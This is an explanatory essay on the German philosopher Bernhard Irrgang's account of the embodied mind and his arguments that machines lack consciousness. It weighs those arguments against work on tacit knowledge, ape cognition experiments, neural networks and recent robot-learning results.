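# Bernhard Irrgang on the embodied mind and machine intelligence

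## Irrgang's writings on brain, body and mind

Bernhard Irrgang (1953–2024) was a German philosopher of technology who taught for more than twenty-five years at the Technical University of Dresden. He held that human thinking is a capacity of a living, skilled and socially formed body, and that neither a separate mental substance nor the brain alone can account for it. He thought that machines have a technical intelligence but no consciousness or point of view of their own.

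Irrgang came to the subject through theology and biology. He was born in Würzburg, according to RelBib's *Irrgang, Bernhard 1953-2024*, an entry in a bibliographic database for the study of religion. He studied philosophy, Catholic theology, German literature and Indology there, and took his first doctorate with a thesis on scepticism in the Enlightenment. He earned a doctorate in theology in 1991, after five years as an assistant at a Munich institute for moral theology. By then he was also teaching bioethics and the philosophy of biotechnology at Munich's Gene Center, according to *Inhaber*, TU Dresden's page on the holder of its chair in the philosophy of technology. He took up that chair in October 1993, retired in April 2019 and died in Dresden on 7 February 2024. In the institute's obituary, *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang gestorben*, his colleague Johannes Rohbeck (2024) counts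 almost thirty monographs, on subjects from sustainability and genetic engineering to robotics.

### The books and papers

Only some of those monographs deal with the mind. The earliest of these, the textbook *Lehrbuch der Evolutionären Erkenntnistheorie* (second edition, 2001), covers evolutionary epistemology, the attempt to explain human cognitive abilities as products of biological evolution.

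Irrgang (2005) turned to artificial humans in *Posthumanes Menschsein*, where he surveyed the main positions on them in literature, AI, robotics and human genetics. According to the publisher, he concluded that technology should aim at intelligent cooperation with people and that replacing them is not a defensible goal. That same year he gave a conference paper, "Ethical Acts in Robotics" (revised in 2006), on whether a robot can act and who is responsible for what it does.

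Irrgang's main book on the mind is *Gehirn und leiblicher Geist* (2007), "Brain and Embodied Mind", subtitled "phenomenological-hermeneutic philosophy of mind". "Embodied mind" (*leiblicher Geist*) is his term for the human mind as a capacity of the body that a person feels and acts through. He widened the theme into a general account of the human being in *Der Leib des Menschen* (2009), "The Human Lived Body", whose subtitle has almost the same pair of adjectives. *Handling technical Power* (2014), an English translation, is more about technology than about mind. In it, Irrgang examines how people deal with technical things and which models and images guide them.

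He continued to work on the subject. According to TU Dresden's *Willkommen an der Professur für Technikphilosophie*, the chair's research themes in his last years there included an anthropology centred on the lived body and developed in debate with AI. *Bernhard Irrgang* (2024), a long article in the review journal *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger*, discusses two further books, one on robot consciousness, automated decisions and transhumanism, and the other on the path from implicit technical knowledge to the design of AI and biotechnology. Irrgang also wrote about AI as a research tool. In *Datenzentrierte Biologie und KI*, he accepts that an "algorithmic turn" has changed biology and sees a new style of thinking in it, but denies that it brings scientific theory to an end. He therefore knew that AI was developing, but the titles of his late books do not show whether he revised his view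 of machine minds.

The most useful text for Irrgang's view is a short paper in English, *Intersubjectivity, “Other Intelligences” and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction*, which sets out how he thinks people should understand one another, animals and robots. The paper circulates online without a date, but Irrgang lists it in the bibliography of his chapter for Funk and Irrgang (2014), *Robotics in Germany and Japan*, as published in the journal *Prajna Vihara*, volume 9, number 2, July to December 2008. It appeared a year after his big book on mind. It predates the rise of deep learning, and the robots he had in mind were ones whose goals and movements engineers had programmed beforehand.

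The 2014 chapter belongs to a volume that came mostly from a Dresden conference held in November 2010. Irrgang reuses whole passages from the 2008 paper, including the remark that there is no fundamental difference between an automatic loom and a humanoid robot. He also takes material from the 2005 book, including a survey of artificial humans in fiction and Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue. Irrgang reports that Kasparov concluded that enough quantity turns into quality, at least in chess. The chapter adds thoughts on emotional software and on the friendlier reputation of robots in Japan. The paper and the chapter had different translators. *Handlungsschema* is "scheme of action" in the paper but "handling schema" in the chapter, where "handling" often means action.

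These two English texts on robots are the firmest evidence for Irrgang's views on machines. He may well have argued the same points at greater length, or on other grounds, in his 2007 book. The chapter gives one hint of what he thought that book had established, citing it and *Der Leib des Menschen* for the claim that the intelligence of humans, animals and artefacts forms three levels of embodied knowledge. In both English texts, Irrgang argues from bodily experience and from what engineers put into machines. He doesn't argue from the soul, although Rohbeck reports that a Christian image of the human being guided his ethics of technology.

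Few other philosophers have commented on these writings, though their comments are friendly. Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology, endorsed *Posthumanes Menschsein* as a book that separates sense from nonsense. A reviewer for the Society for Philosophy and Technology praised it in 2007 for its range, from Descartes's dualism of body and mind to the theory of action. Siby George (2017) reviewed *Handling technical Power* in *Bernhard Irrgang*, a four-page piece in the journal *AI & Society*. The publisher quotes the review's description of Irrgang's arguments as "important, provocative, positive and critical", but publishers pick such lines to sell books, and they are weak evidence that the arguments hold. None of the three was writing about *Gehirn und leiblicher Geist*. German journals may have reviewed that book, but later writers seem to have hardly discussed it, so its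 central claims about the mind have had little public testing.

### A hand that touches and is touched

Irrgang's vocabulary comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that Edmund Husserl founded at the start of the twentieth century. Phenomenologists describe experience as a person lives through it, before any theory of what causes it.

When you press the fingertips of your right hand against the back of your left, the fingers feel something smooth and slightly cool, with bones under the surface. Unlike a piece of fruit, the left hand also feels the fingers touching it. If you shift your attention slightly, the left hand becomes the one that is exploring. Husserl described this double sensation, and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty returned to it in his essay "The Philosopher and His Shadow", which Irrgang takes as his guide. Irrgang puts it briefly, saying that my body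 has its place in the visible world and can also feel, for instance, my right hand.

German has two words for the body. *Körper* is the physical body, which anyone can measure. *Leib* is the lived body, the body as a person feels it and acts through it. Irrgang treats these as one body, so the same hand is both *Körper* and *Leib*. He says that consciousness and the physical body are present together, and that an account of the *Körper* alone is incomplete.

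English blurs the distinction between *Körper* and *Leib*, because "embodied" covers both. That may be why the claim about three levels of embodied knowledge sounds odd coming from him. A robot has a *Körper*, but he denies that it has anything like a human *Leib*. He was more careful in 2008, when he wrote that intelligence embedded in machines, in organisms and in human bodies "is always something different".

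The same hand illustrates the three perspectives that much of his argument depends on. When it aches, I know the ache in the first person, by having it. A doctor who measures its grip strength or looks at an X-ray takes the third-person perspective, that of an outside observer. When someone shakes my hand, I meet them in the second person, as someone who greets me and expects an answer, and neither introspection nor measurement describes what happens between us. According to Irrgang, infants discover this second-person perspective between nine and twelve months, when a child comes to see its mother as a person with intentions and values of her own, distinct from things and other creatures.

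He uses the perspectives to sort the kinds of intelligence. Other human beings are aware of their future and their death and have a model of themselves. Animals have consciousness and perhaps self-consciousness, but only a first-person perspective. Autonomous machines have neither consciousness nor a self-model, and Irrgang gives them no perspective. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed studying consciousness by "heterophenomenology", which treats what people report about their experience as data for an outside observer. Irrgang objects that we know other people in the second person and are outside observers only of animals and machines. He rejects the term "heterophenomenology" in the 2008 paper but still uses it there for his own classification, and he uses it again in 2014.

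If we can observe animals only from outside, Irrgang has to explain how he knows that they have a first-person perspective and that robots lack one. The traditional answer is an argument from analogy. My own behaviour goes with mental states, so similar behaviour in others probably does too. Critics reply that this generalises from a single case. Irrgang answers that a person has many states to go on, including the felt effects of many actions, but this doesn't help much, since all of those states still belong to one person. He also concedes that we can only attribute mental states to others, not describe them. By that standard, his denial of machine consciousness is an attribution too. He says there are "good and plausible reasons" for attributing human intelligence to humans alone. But that excludes animals as much as machines, and he attributes consciousness to animals, so he needs separate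 reasons for denying it to machines.

Attribution is a matter of interpretation, which is the subject of hermeneutics. The word first meant the theory of interpreting texts, and later philosophers extended it to actions and whole ways of life. Irrgang extends it again, to nature and technology. He wants a threefold hermeneutics of "the other" as natural, artificial and human, and he thinks the lived body combines all three. A carpenter's hand, for example, grew as any animal's limb grows, has a grip shaped by years of work with tools, and belongs to a person, who can use it to greet or threaten.

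The carpenter's workshop, with its customs, prices and ordinary knowledge of wood, belongs to what Husserl called the lifeworld (*Lebenswelt*), the everyday world that people take for granted until something makes them reflect on it. Irrgang stresses that this world is technical as well as social throughout, and that people are at home in it because of "coping-mastery", their practical skill in handling things, tools and one another.

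### Two claims about computation

Irrgang contrasted this picture with a way of thinking about the mind that developed alongside the computer. It contains two claims, which he does not always distinguish.

Defenders of the computational theory of mind hold that human thinking is information processing, and that the same thinking could in principle run on different hardware, as one program runs on many makes of computer. On this view, the brain matters for the processing it carries out, and the lived body matters mainly as a source of input and a means of output.

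The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the view that an appropriately programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He contrasted it with weak AI, the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Irrgang writes about robots, which have sensors and limbs as well as programs, so he is concerned with a slightly wider version of strong AI, in which a suitably built or programmed machine would have a mind and not merely simulate one.

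A person can hold either claim without the other. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory, agreed in his reply to Searle that running the right program is not enough for a mind, because the symbols also need the right causal connections to the world. Searle denied that computation makes a brain think, but he allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

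Irrgang rejects both the computational theory of mind and strong AI. Against the computational theory, he follows the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and says that human behaviour is more than the rule-guided processing of a set of elements. Against strong AI, he says that people can only partly formalise tacit knowledge, the knowledge they show in skilled action and cannot fully state as rules, and that this counts against AI ever reaching the status of animal or human intelligence. The two rejections need separate support because even if human thinking is not computation, a machine might come to have a mind in some other way, as Searle allowed. To exclude that possibility, Irrgang needs a further premise, which seems to be that only a living body can have a point of view.

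## How human thinking grows out of an evolved and skilled body

Irrgang's view of the mind starts from a biological theory that he thought was half right. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed an evolutionary reading of Immanuel Kant. Kant had argued that people bring the forms of space, time and causality to experience rather than learning them from it, since without these forms they could have no experience at all. Lorenz accepted this for the individual but not for the species. A foal is born with hooves that suit the steppe because horses with less suitable hooves left fewer offspring. Lorenz thought our basic categories suit the world for the same reason.

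Gerhard Vollmer, a German physicist and philosopher, developed this into a general theory in the 1970s. He treated knowing as a function of the brain and explained the fit between our thinking and the world by selection. For example, monkeys that misjudged the distance to the next branch were less likely to survive and reproduce. The idea attracted followers, mainly in Vienna and Giessen. In *Lehrbuch der Evolutionären Erkenntnistheorie*, Irrgang (2001) dates the movement from 1975 to about 1990. Vollmer called the idea the "true Copernican turn", a criticism of Kant, who had compared his own philosophy to the work of Copernicus.

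### Knowing as something an organism does

Irrgang agrees that human cognitive powers evolved and that people inherit them, but he objects that Lorenz's followers kept an old view of knowing and only gave it a biological basis. He calls this an "intellectualist prejudice". In this view, a knower is a kind of spectator who forms ideas about the world, and evolution explains why so many of those ideas are correct.

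Irrgang contrasts this with the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They described an organism as a system that continually produces and maintains itself, and treated cognition as part of that activity. He also draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who traced how cognitive abilities develop in children. In Piaget's account, a baby forms the notion of a solid, lasting object through months of grasping, dropping and looking for things.

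Irrgang's second complaint is about the classical theory of adaptation, in which mutants appear fully formed and the environment removes the worse ones. He thinks this leaves out how an organism comes to have its abilities at all. In his account, genes and environment construct the organism together, and he thinks their interplay matters especially for human cognition. Eyesight illustrates this, though the example is not his. A baby with dense cataracts may have all the genes for normal vision, but if surgeons remove the cataracts too late, its sight never fully develops.

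Irrgang's own account places the evolution of cognition within a theory of action. According to him, all evolutionary epistemologists assume that human cognitive abilities belong to an embodied mind, evolved, and are partly heritable. But he states this assumption in his own terms, including "embodied mind", which appeared in the title of his main book six years later.

Irrgang somewhat changed his mind about how much weight to give genes. In the textbook, he criticises the Vienna and Giessen school for largely ignoring the genetics of cognitive ability, a line of research that goes back to Francis Galton and that he expects to matter more and more. He notes, however, that Galton's ideas about heredity were wrong and that others used them to justify eugenics. In his 2008 paper on robots, he instead stresses that genes determine the development of the human body far less than that of other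 organisms, and that the human brain therefore depends more on its environment and varies more between individuals. The two claims are compatible, since a trait can be heritable and still need the right surroundings. But he also sees the first signs of human freedom in this dependence, which doesn't follow, because being shaped by surroundings rather than genes doesn't in itself make a brain freer.

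### Origins and validity

Irrgang sets a limit to all such explanations. "Questions of validity are not questions of nature", he writes at the start of the 2008 paper. An account of where a belief came from doesn't settle whether there is good reason to hold it. If a carpenter says that a beam will carry the roof, a biologist may be able to explain why primates became good at judging weights and distances, and so why carpenters are usually right about beams. But somebody still has to load the beam or do the calculation to find out whether this carpenter is right.

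This much fits an evolutionary account of knowing, and Vollmer came close to conceding it. He thought selection had fitted our intuitions only to the middle-sized world our ancestors lived in, which is why atoms and galaxies seem so strange. If so, scientists need something other than intuition to test their claims about atoms. They also need it for the theory of evolution, because biologists had to establish that theory with the same powers of judgement whose reliability it is supposed to explain.

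Irrgang says that questions of validity arise from the conditions under which an embodied human subject comes about, rather than from nature. Few would object if he means only that it takes living people to make and test claims. But if he means that the human kind of body determines what counts as valid, his position has a problem, because that body evolved and validity would then be a question about nature after all, though indirectly. Husserl had attacked a similar mistake in 1900, when he argued that the laws of logic are not laws of how human beings happen to think. Irrgang therefore needs the weaker reading, which stops biologists from justifying beliefs by their evolutionary origins but leaves them free to explain how every part of human thinking arose.

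Other German philosophers have wanted a stronger limit. *Praxisform und Geist* (2013), a review of a book by Pirmin Stekeler-Weithofer, describes his attack on a naturalism that makes biology the leading science of human cognition. He argues instead that our mental abilities depend essentially on the history of human culture. Irrgang would have agreed about culture. But a history of culture is also an account of origins, so it can't settle questions of validity any more than biology can.

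### From the hand-axe to reflection

If knowing is a kind of doing, an account of how thinking developed should start with what people can do. Irrgang's term for this is coping-mastery (*Umgehen-Können*), the unspoken knowledge of how to handle things. People start with certain dispositions, acquire abilities by acting, and extend those abilities by acting further. In *Handling technical Power*, a translation of a 2009 German book, Irrgang (2014) makes coping-mastery the starting point for his whole philosophy of technology. Explicit knowledge, mathematics and science come later. The hand-axe, which he mentions there only in passing, illustrates this order well.

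A toolmaker makes a hand-axe by striking one stone with another at the right angle and force, correcting each blow by the feel and sound of the last. Nobody learns this from a description, and the archaeologist Miriam Haidle, in *Auf Umwegen zu menschlichem Denken*, says the same of cycling. A child has to sit on the saddle and learn to coordinate pedalling, steering, braking and balance. Once the child's muscles and senses have developed routines, the child can attend to unusual events, such as a ball rolling into the road. Irrgang's account needs an explanation of how bodily skill could make room for thought, and Haidle's example supplies one. A toolmaker who no longer has to attend to every blow can think about the shape of the finished axe.

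The maker must also treat the stone as a means to something, such as cutting hide. Irrgang says that understanding a technical object means knowing in what circumstances people can use it and what may follow. He uses a hammer to show that this knowledge goes beyond the object. In the toolbox the hammer has no definite purpose. A carpenter uses it to build a roof truss, and a murderer could use the same hammer to kill. Its significance depends on what people do with it and on the social setting in which they do it.

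Irrgang then adds language, which he derives from manual dexterity in the 2008 paper. He doesn't explain there how dexterity produced language, but an example he takes from Aristotle for a different purpose suggests a possible link. A helmsman knows what form a rudder should have, and the shipbuilder knows which wood to make it from. People who divide their work like this have to tell each other what they need and talk about a rudder that doesn't exist yet.

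Human speech also allows abstraction, drawing and formal notation. Irrgang thinks that large building works drove this development, because houses, temples, weirs and irrigation systems required constructive thinking that people could increasingly translate into mathematics. The last step is reflection, in which people think about their own knowledge and actions. He counts reflection, along with rationality and freedom of action, among the potentials that a surplus of unspoken skill gave humans.

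Irrgang concedes that not all human thinking remains tied to the body and its concerns. He says technical construction has produced thinking that is no longer embedded in everyday life, feeling and communication. His claim is about where this detached thinking came from, and it leaves open what it would take to do such thinking once it exists.

The order Irrgang gives is plausible, but he cites no archaeological evidence for it in the 2008 paper, and he asserts the steps after tool use more than he explains them. Many animals have remarkable bodily skills but have never developed geometry. Ihde and Malafouris (2019), in *Homo faber revisited*, offer a better account of what was different about humans. They accept that other animals make and use tools, but argue that humans differ because the things they made, and the skills of making them, changed the makers in turn. On this account, a hand-axe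 matters less as a sign of intelligence than as one of the things that helped produce it. Korth (2025), in *Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness*, describes a similar process in Darwinian terms, in which people copy tools, modify them and keep the ones that serve their needs. But if Korth's title refers to every kind of consciousness, Irrgang could not have agreed, because he attributed consciousness to animals that have no evolving tools.

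This kind of feedback requires skills to pass from one person to another, so it matters that infants discover other persons late in their first year. Irrgang values this discovery mainly for its part in morality and in the child's sense of self. But he also follows the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who says that at around the age of one, children move beyond simple face-to-face exchange and begin to take in the practical setting of what others do. For example, a child who sees that its father is trying to drive in a nail can begin to learn what hammers are for, whereas a younger baby may just enjoy the noise.

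The American psychologist Michael Tomasello built a theory of human uniqueness on this ability. The philosopher Wolfgang Welsch explains in *Just what is it that makes homo sapiens so different, so appealing?* that Tomasello traced everything special about humans, from poetry to space travel, to a single factor, which is that we understand other humans as agents with intentions. Irrgang instead lists several factors: fine motor skills, speech, self-awareness and a different kind of intentionality. This makes his account harder to refute but also less informative.

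### The brain as part of a living body

Irrgang starts from the skilled use of the hands, but he must also explain the brain's role. Here he argues mainly against epiphenomenalism, the view that the will is a by-product of neural activity. On this view, one neural impulse causes both an arm movement and the feeling of having willed it, and we mistake the feeling for the cause of the movement. Irrgang objects that this contradicts our self-awareness. The objection is weak, because an epiphenomenalist predicts this self-awareness and holds that it misleads us.

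Irrgang could have found a stronger argument in evolution. William James pointed out in 1890 that burns hurt and food tastes good, which is hard to explain if feelings have no effects. Selection could not have matched pain to injury unless pain affected what animals did. An epiphenomenalist can reply that selection worked on the brain state alone and that the feeling came with it, but then it is a coincidence that the feeling is unpleasant.

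The Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs worked out a much fuller account of the brain at about the same time. Neither of Irrgang's English texts on robots cites Fuchs, and Irrgang's arguments are his own. In *Das Gehirn*, a set of slides on his 2008 book of that name, Fuchs calls the brain an organ of relation that mediates between the body, the environment and other people, and keeps changing as it does so. He attributes thinking to the whole person.

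Fuchs (2011), in *Hirnwelt oder Lebenswelt?*, argues against neuroscientists who hold that each brain constructs the world its owner experiences, including the felt body. They cite the rubber-hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a rubber hand on a table and the subject's real hand, hidden underneath, in the same rhythm until the subject feels the touch in the rubber one. Fuchs responds with the example of a patient with a nail wound who points to where the foot hurts, and a doctor who looks there and finds the injury. If each of them perceived only a space that their own brain had made up, there would be no common foot to point to. He thinks the felt body can shift its limits because this is useful, as when a blind man feels the ground at the tip of his stick or a practised driver feels the road under the tyres.

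The doctor's visit is a good argument against the claim that the world we perceive is a private illusion, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that each brain builds a model of one real world. Two such models could represent the foot in the same way because the same foot caused both. Fuchs at least offers an argument, whereas Irrgang, in the 2008 paper, mostly appeals to how acting feels.

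Irrgang also draws on some brain research. In his chapter for the Funk and Irrgang volume, he traces human empathy to natural dispositions in the brain, such as mirror neurons. These cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. But researchers first discovered them in macaques, so he can't use them to distinguish humans from other animals.

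### Apes and other minds

Irrgang separates humans sharply from other animals. He admits that researchers have underestimated the unspoken knowledge of mammals, and he grants chimpanzees a variety of mental states. Yet he calls it absurd to compare them with humans, because they lack a human lived body and the abilities that go with it. He says that even what seems animal in us is specifically human. The chapter in Funk and Irrgang gives the example of a gull that knows how to deal with a clam. The gull has practical knowledge, but only as an individual. It has no "systematic world knowledge", by which Irrgang means the collected skill of a whole world of people, including the awareness that they will die.

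Part of this is true by definition. If an ability counts as human only when a human body has it, no experiment could show that an ape has it too. But researchers can test his doubts about what apes understand. He says that even if chimpanzees pass the mirror test, there are substantial doubts about whether they can identify the mental states of others, or even their own.

In the mirror test, researchers put a spot of dye on an animal's face without its noticing and see whether it uses a mirror to find the spot. Irrgang is right that success doesn't prove any knowledge of mental states, but as a philosopher of the lived body, he should have found the result more interesting. A chimpanzee that looks in the mirror and touches its own brow has connected the body it feels with the body others can see, and Irrgang says these two sides of the body belong together.

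Newer experiments on how apes understand other minds count more strongly against his view. For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, including Tomasello, tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a man sees a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The figure leaves while the man is away fetching a stick. As the man came back to strike, 30 apes looked at one haystack or the other, and 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure to be. In a second film, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. A split as uneven as the first would occur by chance about one time in ten, and one as uneven as the second less than one time in fifty.

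Gaze tests of this kind have been hard to replicate. When Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four of them with human subjects, only one reliably gave the original result, and it too failed once they removed flaws in its design. A later experiment is therefore helpful because it relied on what apes did rather than where they looked. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Krupenye had someone hide a treat under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. The bonobo's human partner, who would hand over the treat if he found it, either had or had not seen where it was hidden. When he had not, the bonobos pointed to the cup about a second and a half sooner, and in roughly 20 per cent more of the trials.

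Only three bonobos took part, all used to people, and one was Kanzi, famous for learning to communicate with symbols on a keyboard. They may have learned a simple rule, such as pointing when something has blocked the partner's view. Even so, Irrgang's scheme does not allow for a bonobo that adjusts its pointing to what its partner has seen, since he grants animals "merely" a first-person perspective. This makes his doubts, which were reasonable in 2008, much harder to defend now.

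The experiments don't challenge Irrgang's claim about systematic world knowledge. No ape has shown anything like the accumulated skill of a carpenter's trade, with its names for tools and its rules for calculating loads. Tomasello himself had changed his view of what separates humans from apes some years before the film experiment. He came to think that apes do understand others as agents with goals, but that only humans can form a goal together and share attention to it. That would suit Irrgang's emphasis on common practice rather well, but it makes the human difference depend on how people cooperate, and it is not obvious that only beings with human bodies could cooperate in that way.

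## Why Irrgang denies that thinking is computation

Irrgang accepts that machines can take over much human work. In his view, engineers can build the outwardly describable part of an action, which he calls an action schema (*Handlungsschema*), into a machine. Windisch (2019), in *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung*, quotes the definition from Irrgang's "Ethical Acts in Robotics", which requires that "the intentionality and the goal of action are preliminarily modelled". This means that somebody has decided beforehand what the action is for and how it should go.

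Irrgang gives the example of the textile industry, where he says the makers of spinning and weaving machines transferred human patterns of manufacture into mechanical production. The history of spinning fits this well, because engineers found mechanical equivalents for skills that spinners exercised by touch. A hand spinner draws out loose fibres, twists them into yarn and winds the yarn onto a spindle, judging the tension by feel. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1779 drew and twisted many threads at once, but a skilled spinner still had to guide the winding. Around 1830 Richard Roberts built a mule that did the winding too.

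This explains Irrgang's remark that an automatic loom and a humanoid robot do not differ in kind, since people have fixed the goal and the procedure of both. He expects engineers to extend action schemas from manufacturing to perception and movement, so that robots can serve non-technical ends, but he denies that this would be fundamentally new. According to Windisch, he even thinks robots are better than people at some routine actions when conditions are stable. He also says that people have "implanted a part of our instrumental tacit knowledge into machines", a concession that is hard to reconcile with his main argument.

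### Frames and horizons

Conditions in a home are much less stable than in a mill, and AI researchers found early on that they are hard to describe. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to represent actions in formal logic. They could write down what an action changes, but their formulas didn't imply what stays the same. In one example, they had to add a separate statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might need one such statement for each combination of an action and a fact that can change, so a robot with 50 actions in a kitchen described by 1,000 facts would need up to 50,000, nearly all of them trivial. This was the original frame problem. Logicians later solved most of it with general rules under which a fact persists unless some listed action changes it.

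Philosophers used the same name for the broader problem of how a thinker finds the few facts that matter to a decision without first going through all the others. Almost any fact might turn out to be relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls the battery out on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through irrelevant consequences, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) lists the frame problem among the classical problems of AI, alongside the objections of Searle and Dreyfus.

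Suppose a family asks a household robot to clear the table after dinner. Its engineers have given it lists of objects and actions, and the goal of an empty table with the crockery in the dishwasher and the scraps in the bin. McCarthy and Hayes's problem is to represent that moving a plate also moves the peas on it but not the chairs. The broader problem arises when one plate still has a full portion on it because the daughter is working late and hasn't eaten. The engineers can add a rule that the robot leaves full plates alone, but the next week a child feels sick and leaves a full plate that nobody wants kept.

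In Irrgang's terms, this robot behaves within a frame, a set of options that someone fixed beforehand. The father who clears the same table acts within a horizon, the open field of meaning that comes from his own situation and concerns. He has been half listening for the front door all evening, so he notices the full plate rather than the pattern on the tablecloth, without consulting a list of exceptions about plates. Irrgang thinks the frame problem belongs to theories that treat the mind as a system of representations. If we look at experience instead, he says, we find that an embodied person "designs its own emotional-mental horizons", whereas a robot needs a technician to supply its frame.

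This idea is reasonable. If people find the relevant facts through what they care about, a machine that cares about nothing must find them some other way. But Irrgang says very little about how caring picks out the right facts, and his treatment of animals raises a difficulty. He says that animals also live in frames, made up of behavioural patterns that nature determines. Yet a fox crossing a farmyard doesn't stall over irrelevant facts. Either a frame can be rich enough to deal with relevance, and a machine's frame might be too, or foxes have something like horizons without any human culture.

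### The argument from tacit knowledge

Irrgang also has a more general argument, which is scattered over the 2008 paper. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People can understand one another's words and actions only within a shared culture.
2. Skill in living and working in that culture includes tacit knowledge.
3. Nobody can fully formalise this tacit knowledge.
4. A machine has only what people have formalised and given to it.
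5. So machine intelligence will not become human intelligence.

The premise about shared culture comes from Dreyfus. Irrgang cites the 1985 German edition of *What Computers Can't Do* for the point that people work out the sense of words from context. He says that compiling a plausible register of terms takes enormous effort even for a single domain. He also borrows a list of human abilities that Dreyfus had used since the 1960s. People have a fringe of awareness around whatever they attend to, they tolerate ambiguity, they separate the essential from the inessential, and they see how parts make up a whole. For instance, a chess player may notice a weak corner of the board without having examined the rest square by square.

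Irrgang relies partly on Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, for the premise about formalisation. He cites Collins's *Artificial Experts* for the point that people can often find a rule that fits an action afterwards, but that the rule doesn't hold for future actions. The rule about full plates failed this way. In his introduction to *Handling technical Power*, Irrgang also cites Collins and Robert Evans for the view that intelligence is bodily and needs a social setting. Collins and Evans emphasise the social setting more. They argued that someone with very little use of their body could learn to talk like an expert by spending enough time in conversation with experts. If so, a lot of human understanding is conveyed through language, and a system trained on a great deal of language might acquire some of it.

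Irrgang claims, without citing anyone, that machines have only what people have formalised. He says that a robot cannot give itself instructions and is bound to those it was built with.

An example from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made tacit knowledge a topic of study, both supports and weakens Irrgang's case. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. The radius *r* of a balanced curve is given by 1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*², where *v* is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists roughly follow this formula without knowing it, and a child who knew it would still need the practice that Haidle describes. But an engineer can use the formula to build a bicycle that balances itself.

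The example also shows why the argument is weak against the computational theory of mind. Cyclists' inability to state a rule is no evidence that their brains don't compute one. Defenders of the theory have always assumed that people are unaware of most of their mental processing, just as children speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Collins more usefully distinguished balancing, which he thought a machine could manage, from riding in traffic, which he thought was the hard part because it depends on changing social conventions.

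### Systems that learn from examples

Irrgang's argument is hardest to defend for machines whose rules nobody writes. A neural network is a long calculation with very many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network may recognise faces, although no engineer could write down what makes a face recognisable.

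The word "formalise" is ambiguous here. If formalising a skill means stating it as rules, Irrgang is right that people can't do it completely, but machines aren't limited to what people have formalised. If it means putting the skill in some exact form, such as a list of weights, then machines do have only what is formal, but a carpenter's inability to explain what his hands do is no evidence that his skill couldn't take such a form. The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of the word, and Irrgang doesn't support both in either sense.

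Irrgang did know about neural networks, which connectionists use to model thinking. He writes that connectionism in AI rests on a "positivistic-mechanistic and reductionistic model of the human mind", but gives no separate argument for this in the 2008 paper. The remark comes in a passage about software agents, and he then asks whether any human thinking escapes everyday life. Even if the connectionists' theory of the mind is crude, their networks might learn more than we would expect from it. Windisch quotes a more direct passage from 2006, in which Irrgang imagines very flexible robots with some "learning competence" and says that even these would not become human. He adds that humans have theoretical knowledge in a philosophical sense and can act morally. In the quoted passage, he does not explain why learning couldn't overcome this difference.

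Dreyfus took networks more seriously. The edition that Irrgang cites appeared just before their revival in the later 1980s, and it criticises AI built from explicit rules. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, conceded that networks might produce intelligent behaviour without any formal theory of the world, so his main objection did not apply to them. He now worried about how networks generalise, because any set of examples can be extended in many ways and a network may pick up a resemblance that no human would care about. The brothers described a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees, until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had different lighting. The story may be a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.

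The brothers thought that a network would need to share human needs and emotions, and have a body that moves and gets hurt like a human one, to generalise as people do. Irrgang could have used this argument, because it starts from how machines learn and explains what the body is for. It is also testable, since it implies that machines without such bodies will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

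### Robots in unfamiliar situations

Robots often fail at tasks they were not trained on. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports success rates for π0.5, a robot-control model trained on data from several robots and from the web. Among the tasks in its training, it took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar in 87 per cent of attempts, but it never managed to place cups on a holder. On unfamiliar tasks it succeeded 24 per cent of the time on average. Its successes included turning off a light and putting rubbish in a bin, and its failures included closing a laptop lid.

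New objects seem to be less difficult for robots than new tasks. The robot in *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) was trained on about 20 hours of recorded practice with 20 objects, as well as data from other robots. It then picked up objects not among the 20 and put them in a container in 85 per cent of trials. Irrgang's view would suggest this pattern, since an unfamiliar object does not change the frame of the task.

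Robots are getting better at new tasks, however. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a simulated test in which models train on 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks. All the models its developers compared did worst on longer tasks that were not among the 300, although some occasionally succeeded. Four months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported an average of 57.4 per cent over the whole test, 10.8 points above the previous best, with the largest improvement on those unfamiliar longer tasks. If robots faced a barrier in principle, progress should slow as they approached it, and these results do not yet show a slowdown.

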